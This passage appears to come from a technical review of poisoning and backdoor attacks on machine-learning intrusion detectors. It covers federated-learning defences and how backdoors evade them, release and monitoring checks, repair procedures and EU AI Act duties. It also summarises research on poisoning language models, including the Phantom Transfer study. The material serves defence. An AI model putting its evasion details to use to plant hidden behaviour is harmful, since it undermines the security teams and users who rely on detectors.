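The backdoor passed most of the checks because its updates were small and pointed in a normal direction. The trimmed mean stopped it almost completely, perhaps because the trigger used three minor features whose parameters honest sites hardly changed. Multi-Krum either stopped the backdoor or let it through completely in each run. The paper reports that multi-Krum failed in five of ten runs and that the backdoor's average success rate was 40%. One of these figures must be wrong, because five complete failures would make the average at least 50%. When the attackers tripled the size of their updates, the backdoor's success rate against multi-Krum fell below 1%.

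Nguyen and colleagues also found that using less malware traffic can help an attacker evade screening. They tested a defence that sorts updates into two groups and discards the smaller one, in a setup where 25 of 100 homes had infected devices. The defence removed the poisoned updates when malware traffic equalled 30% of normal traffic. At 20% it failed, and after three rounds the detector accepted all the malware traffic. The researchers treat this defence as representative of methods such as Krum, but they did not test Krum itself.

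Shrinking large updates and adding random noise to the shared model did not stop the attack either. The strongest noise made the detector flag 5.8% of normal traffic, but the backdoor still worked.

### When honest sites look like attackers

Partners train a detector together because their networks face different attacks, but this also makes their updates differ. If only one pumping station has recorded a certain attack, its update may be the furthest from the rest. A strict coordinator will then discard it, even though it is the only update that reflects that attack.

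Aljumaily and colleagues measured this by comparing each site's mix of traffic with that of the trusted set. With no attack, multi-Krum accepted 93.5% of updates from the most typical third of sites but only 40.7% from the least typical third. It rejected 30% of updates overall because the researchers had configured it for three attackers among ten sites.

A strict size limit had a similar effect. Lowering PVBRF-ID's limit from 3.5 to 1.5 times the reference raised the share of honest updates it rejected from 0.9% to 43.5%. It then accepted only 33.7% of updates from the least typical sites. The researchers chose the higher limit partly by using the evaluation data, so another partnership would have to find its own limit.

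Without an attack, Multi-Krum's macro-F1 was only 0.016 lower than that of plain averaging. But macro-F1 is the equally weighted average of the F1 scores for all 15 classes, so a fall of 0.24 in a single attack class would produce the same difference. Screening updates therefore needs the same check of each attack type as filtering records.

In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) tested how defences against backdoors perform as sites' data become more different. Ten sites, two of them malicious, trained a shared detector on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with six runs per setting. FLTrust gives more weight to updates that agree with one computed from trusted data. RepGuard, the researchers' own method, compares how the sites' models process trusted records. The table gives the backdoor's average success rate.

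| Difference between sites | Plain average | FLTrust | RepGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Very large | 100% | 86% | 48% |
| Large | 92% | 99% | 64% |
| Moderate | 98% | 98% | 58% |
| Small | 98% | 98% | 94% |

RepGuard had its best result where the sites differed most and helped little where they were similar. A defence can therefore work even when sites differ. However, RepGuard's result in the first row had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points, so the trend is uncertain.

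Trigger strength mattered more. With a weak trigger, the backdoor succeeded 10% of the time against RepGuard, 23% against FLTrust and 40% against plain averaging. With a trigger four times as strong, it succeeded almost every time against all three. With an even stronger trigger, the defences failed on two of the three datasets. On the third, NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, the best version of RepGuard cut the backdoor's success rate from 99.9% to 40%. Tusar and Sazid list Krum and the trimmed mean among their baselines, but their tables include no results for either. The study therefore does not confirm the trimmed mean's success against Aljumaily and colleagues' backdoor.

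The researchers also rebuilt a defence called P4P from its published description. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, their version had a macro-F1 of 0.275, lower than the 0.296 of plain averaging under the same attack. They suspect that it excluded honest sites with unusual traffic, but they blame their reconstruction and missing details rather than the original method.

Grouping similar sites could reduce the conflict, because the coordinator would compare each site only with its peers. Merzouk describes a scheme by Sun and colleagues that groups similar networks, although its purpose was to fit the detector to different kinds of traffic. However, small groups are easier to take over, since two attackers among ten sites would make up half of a group of four if both were placed in it.

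### What encrypted aggregation hides

Updates can reveal sensitive information. Aljumaily and colleagues estimated each site's mix of normal traffic and attacks from unencrypted updates, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true mix. A coordinator could therefore learn which attacks each partner is experiencing.

Secure aggregation hides each site's update by revealing only the sum of the updates. In one version, each site splits every number into two random-looking parts and sends them to separate servers. A site might split 0.12 into 0.75 and −0.63. Each server adds up the parts it receives, and adding the two totals gives the sum for all sites. As long as the servers don't share the individual parts, neither can read a site's update.

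The coordinator then can't take a median, drop extreme values or measure the distance between updates, because these require the individual numbers. It also can't tell which site is responsible if the shared detector gets worse.

PVBRF-ID restores some checks by having the two servers jointly test the size and direction of each update, learning only whether it passed. This took about 19 times as much communication as ordinary federated learning, though the figure is partly an estimate because the researchers simulated some of the cryptography. The direction test compares each update with a reference, which must come from trusted data. When the researchers used the previous round's combined update as the reference instead, two attackers gradually gained control of it. The system then rejected 85% of honest updates, and macro-F1 fell to 0.012.

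Even with a trusted reference, these checks did not stop the backdoor. Shrinking updates, adding noise and limiting the combined change to each parameter reduced the backdoor's success rate to 15%, but also lowered macro-F1 from 0.708 to 0.680. Sites can still screen their own records before training, when a router could catch an infected device's traffic, but the coordinator cannot confirm that they have done so.

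## Accepting, monitoring and repairing a retrained detector

NIST notes that in the known real cases of poisoning, including those at Gmail and VirusTotal, the attackers prepared their samples after a first model was in use and counted on later updates to train on them. Defenders should therefore treat any retrained model as a candidate, whether one organisation or several trained it, and keep the current model in service until the candidate passes a fixed series of checks.

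### The release procedure

1. Hold new records back for a set time, such as 14 days, before they can enter training.
2. Cap the number of records from any one machine, account or supplier.
3. Record where each batch came from and store its hash, which changes if anyone alters the file.
4. Train the candidate, and save the software versions, settings and random starting values with it.
5. Compare the candidate with the current model on the trusted reference set, separately for each attack type.
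6. Run both models on recent traffic and review the flows on which they disagree.
7. Release the candidate to a few sensors first, then to the rest.

The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, describes what can happen without a delay. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied and get the edit into training sets before anyone reverts it. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia, and recommends freezing edits long enough for reviewers to check them.

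A detector that trains every Sunday at midnight on everything collected until then has the same weakness. Waiting before training on new data means the detector learns new attacks later. Analysts could let verified examples of a new attack skip the wait, but very few people should be allowed to do this.

The cap on flows from each machine should be an absolute number as well as a percentage. In a training set of a million flows, a 1% limit lets one machine supply 10,000. Severi and colleagues' attack often worked at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which here is only 1,000 flows. With a limit of 100 flows per machine, the attacker would need ten machines to supply that many. Such a low limit also excludes most of a busy server's traffic, so the program should pick the server's 100 flows at random from the whole period. If it takes the first 100, the detector may learn only what the server does at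 the start of the period.

A hash proves that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash, but not that the file was clean at that time. Hashes are most useful for downloaded data, because some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired address and put a different file there. According to the NSA guidance, $60 was enough to poison one image collection effectively this way.

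For stored data, the guidance recommends a log that accepts additions but no deletions or changes, with each revision signed by the person who made it. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the defender should abort training and audit the whole database. An insider with signing rights can still enter a false label, but the log will show whose key signed it.

### What a trusted reference set can show

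The reference set is a sample, so the recall measured on it differs somewhat from the detector's true recall. The typical size of this difference is the standard error,

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where *p* is the recall and *n* is the number of examples of the attack. With a recall of 95% and 200 examples, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. If recall falls by ten points, the candidate will catch about 170 of the 200 attacks instead of 190. That is a difference of more than six standard errors, so the defender will notice it.

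The table assumes a recall of 95% and treats a fall of three standard errors as clearly visible. With ten examples, the standard error is about 7 points. A candidate whose true recall has fallen to 85% will still catch at least nine of the ten attacks 54% of the time, so that fall can easily go unnoticed.

| Examples of the attack | Standard error, in points | Smallest clearly visible fall, in points |
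|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 6.9 | 21 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 9 |
| 200 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 0.3 | 1 |

A limit of two standard errors would detect smaller falls, but with 15 attack types, chance alone would push at least one past that limit in roughly 29% of releases, compared with about 2% for a limit of three standard errors.

Because both models classify the same examples, the defender can also count the verdicts that changed. Suppose the candidate misses 24 attacks that the current model caught and catches four that the current model missed. If the two models were equally good, each of these 28 changes would be equally likely to favour either model. A split at least this unfavourable to the candidate would then occur by chance about once in 11,000 comparisons.

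These calculations assume that the examples are independent. Two hundred flows from one port scan mostly show whether the detector recognises that scan, so the defender should count attack sessions as well as flows.

The benign part of the set has to be larger because false alarms are rare. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 1,000 benign flows produce about ten false alarms. A rise to 1.5% would add only five, which could be chance. With 10,000 flows, the same rise would take the number from about 100 to 150, a difference of five standard errors. On a network with 100,000 benign flows a day, it would add 500 false alarms a day.

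No test on clean data can reveal an unknown trigger, however large the reference set. NIST cites research showing that defenders cannot distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without making assumptions about the attack. A good score is therefore evidence only that the detector still works in general and still detects the listed attack types.

### Reviewing disagreements and releasing in stages

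Recent traffic has no verified labels, but defenders can still run the current detector and the retrained candidate on it and compare their alarms. Suppose the two disagree on 2,000 of a day's million flows, with the candidate raising 1,400 new alarms and dropping 600 old ones. Analysts should start with the dropped alarms, because someone who wants to hide an attack needs the detector to stop flagging it. If 400 of the 600 involve the same outside server, one investigation may explain most of them.

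Some disagreement between detectors is normal, because even two neural networks trained on the same data will classify some flows differently if their random starting values differ. If the defender trains such a pair and they disagree on 1,800 flows, then 2,000 disagreements between the detectors being compared is unremarkable, though a cluster around one server would still deserve attention.

This review can expose targeted poisoning that the reference set misses, but only if the attacker is already sending the traffic that the poison is meant to hide before the new detector is released. The comparison should also include a model from several months earlier, to catch gradual poisoning.

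In the first stage of the release, the candidate scores live traffic while the old model still makes the decisions. The candidate then takes over at a few sensors, where the old model keeps running and either model can raise an alarm. This causes more false alarms, but if the candidate misses an attack that the old model recognises, there is still an alarm.

### Monitoring after release

NIST says availability attacks are usually detectable through ordinary measures such as precision and recall, because they damage performance widely. It calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against.

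The speed of a change is a poor way to tell whether an intrusion detector's training data has been poisoned or has drifted, meaning changed naturally over time. According to the NSA guidance, gradual changes more likely indicate drift, and abrupt, dramatic ones an attack. But attackers can poison a detector gradually, as Rubinstein and colleagues showed, and a software update can change a network's traffic overnight.

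Replaying known attacks is a more direct check. A defender could replay 20 attacks of each type every week and investigate if the detector misses four or more of any type. If true recall is 95%, the detector would miss that many by chance in about 1.6% of weeks for each type. If recall for a type had fallen to 75%, the first weekly replay would trigger an investigation about 77% of the time.

### Repair after a finding

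When analysts find that the detector has learned from contaminated data, the order of the work matters.

1. Freeze retraining, including any automatic use of the detector's own verdicts as labels.
2. Return to the last trusted model.
3. Work out which period and which sources the contamination affects.
4. Remove those records and retrain from scratch.
5. Test the new model with the attack that exposed the problem, as well as with the usual reference set.

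The last model a defender can trust is often older than the last one that seemed to work. Suppose a detector retrains every week on records that are at least 14 days old, and the earliest known poisoned record dates from 3 May. The model trained on 17 May could have used that record, so the defender has to return to the one trained on 10 May. The defender can test this choice by replaying the attack against every saved model. If the 10 May model catches the attack and the 17 May model misses it, the date is probably right. If all of them miss it, either the contamination started earlier or the detector could never recognise the attack.

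An old model will not recognise attacks that the detector has learned since. Signatures or hand-written rules can cover the most important ones until the repair is finished.

To find the source of the poison, the defender can retrain the detector without the data from each supplier or group of machines in turn and see whether it recovers. This can fail if two sources each contain enough poison to cause the same error, because the error remains when only one is removed. NIST describes a more precise technique called poison forensics, which traces an attack on the deployed model back to the training records responsible. The defender should also recheck every label the contaminated detector assigned, because retraining on wrong labels would bring the errors back.

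Investigators need a sealed copy of suspicious data to establish what happened, although the NSA guidance advises against storing such data. Removing a small amount of poison is safer than following the guidance's suggestion to outnumber it with clean data, since Souly and colleagues found that extra clean examples hardly weakened backdoors in language models.

The final test needs enough replays of the attack to estimate how often the repaired detector misses it. If the detector catches all of 60 independent replays, the defender can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 5% of such replays. Some replays should vary the attack slightly, because a detector can learn to recognise the exact version that analysts found and still miss others.

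### Full retraining or forgetting

Full retraining removes the influence of every record that the defender leaves out. It can take a long time, so some methods try to remove the influence of particular records from an existing model instead. For both approaches, the defender must first find the bad records.

For simple models, forgetting looks easy. If a detector stores the average μ of *n* records, removing *m* records with the sum *S* gives a new average of

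(nμ − S)/(n − m).

But subtracting poisoned records can leave a model that differs from one that never saw them. In the detector that Kloft and Laskov studied, poisoned points move the centre, which affects which later points the detector accepts. Subtracting the poisoned points does not reverse those later decisions.

Exact forgetting takes less computation with partition voting because each record affects only one model. If the training data is split into 50 parts and all flows from a given machine go to the same part, removing one compromised machine means retraining one model, about a fiftieth of the work. If a hash spread the flows at random instead, removing 50 poisoned flows would mean retraining about 32 of the 50 models. In an ordinary random forest, removing even a single record affects about 63% of the trees. In gradient boosting, a change to the first tree can affect all the later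 ones.

For a single neural network, some methods estimate how the unwanted records changed the parameters and reverse that change. The estimate becomes less reliable as the number of unwanted records grows. There is little evidence on how well these methods work for intrusion detectors. In the nearest test on network traffic, Severi and colleagues tried Selective Amnesia, which aims to make a network forget a trigger instead of particular records. It did not fully stop the attack. NIST also describes backdoors designed to survive when a defender retrains only the last few layers of a network on clean data.

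A defender who knows which records are bad should retrain fully without them whenever time allows. An older model can protect the network during retraining, so there is little reason to rely on an approximate method.

### Judging a claimed defence

Many filters, repairs and training methods that a defender might adopt have impressive test results. Five questions help the defender judge how much to trust those results.

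| Question | Example of the problem |
|---|---|
| Did the attacker know about the defence? | Apruzzese and colleagues' transformation of stored flows works only while the attacker does not know about it |
| Did the defence need clean data? | Selective Amnesia failed on botnet traffic with clean data equal to 1% of the training set |
| How many good records did it remove? | A nearest-neighbour filter removed 11% of the clean emails and caught about half of the poison |
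| Could the attack occur in actual traffic? | Spelter and colleagues edited feature values and did not report producing the triggers on a network |
| Were the benchmark's labels sound? | Corrections to CICIDS2017 raised one model's F1 on botnet traffic from 0.60 to 0.99 |

The question about the attacker's knowledge matters most, because a defence tested only against older attacks may still fail against one designed to beat it. NIST reports that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 published defences against evasion by designing an attack for each one, and it cites their advice to test new defences in the same way.

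Testing a defence with unrealistic attacks can make it look stronger or weaker than it is. Two studies that NIST cites, both covering network security, found that attacks designed for continuous data such as images produce impossible examples when applied directly to constrained data. A filter may catch these examples easily because no real connection could look like them. An impossible attack may also defeat a defence that would stop every real attack.

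It also helps to ask whether a defence would work if the defender knew everything about the attack. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models in *Phantom Transfer*. They told one model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to ordinary prompts, then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the target. The researchers applied 11 defences to the data, including a filter given a full description of the attack and a program that reworded every answer, but none reliably stopped the attack.

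The study is a reason not to rely on filters alone, but its conditions differed greatly from those of a flow detector. In most of the tests, every training example was poisoned, whereas an outsider can usually supply only a small part of a detector's data. The attack's success also depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, the reverse of what Souly and colleagues found. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of where data came from with audits of the whole dataset and of the trained model. Their own audits of trained models found the attack only some of the time, and did worse when a password triggered the behaviour.

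### What official texts require

Neither the NIST taxonomy nor the NSA guidance is binding. To counter targeted poisoning, NIST recommends access controls, checks on the data and proof of its origin, but warns that most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), which announced the NSA guidance on 22 May, encourages federal bodies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The guidance recommends revalidating a model whenever new data or user feedback enters it, so a detector that retrains weekly would need revalidating every week.

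The European Union's AI Act imposes relevant legal duties only for "high-risk" systems. Article 10 requires providers to manage the origin, labelling and cleaning of training, validation and test data, which must be as free of errors as possible. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of data and pre-trained components. It also requires providers of systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

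The EU AI Act sets no maximum poisoning rate or minimum recall. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets the Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements as requiring resilience against performance disruptions, and aims to inform the standards and measurement methods that will have to specify those requirements. Recital 76, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 76*, lists data poisoning among the attacks that providers should guard against. Recitals explain a law's purpose and guide its interpretation, but do not themselves create duties.

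Most stand-alone intrusion detectors probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. That category includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but Recital 55, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, states that components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes should not qualify as safety components". The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives a closely matching example, a system that monitors an energy grid's network traffic and alerts security staff to possible intrusions. Such a system is not high-risk if it works independently of the systems that control the grid. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, reports the same distinction.

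The word "solely" matters for detectors that also influence physical operations. The Commission's page lists anomaly detection in grid operating data as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns, but lists a very similar system as not high-risk if a human operator checks the anomalies. A company whose detector can trigger a shutdown therefore cannot assume that the exemption applies.

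The European Union narrowed the Act's definition of a safety component in 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the pre-publication text of the amendments, explains that the old definition was unclear and could have made too many systems high-risk. The new articles exclude systems used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency. Cybersecurity is not on that list, so its exemption still depends on the recital.

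It is less certain whether detectors built into products count as high-risk. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that the Commission had interpreted the rules for wireless devices as making AI-based cybersecurity components high-risk. Under the amendments, a product no longer meets one of the conditions for that category if it needs an outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety. This may exempt a detector in an ordinary wireless router, but the amendments give radio spectrum and interference as examples of such risks and do not mention cybersecurity.

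The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. However, those intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amended provision does not specify whether routine retraining on new data counts as a significant design change.
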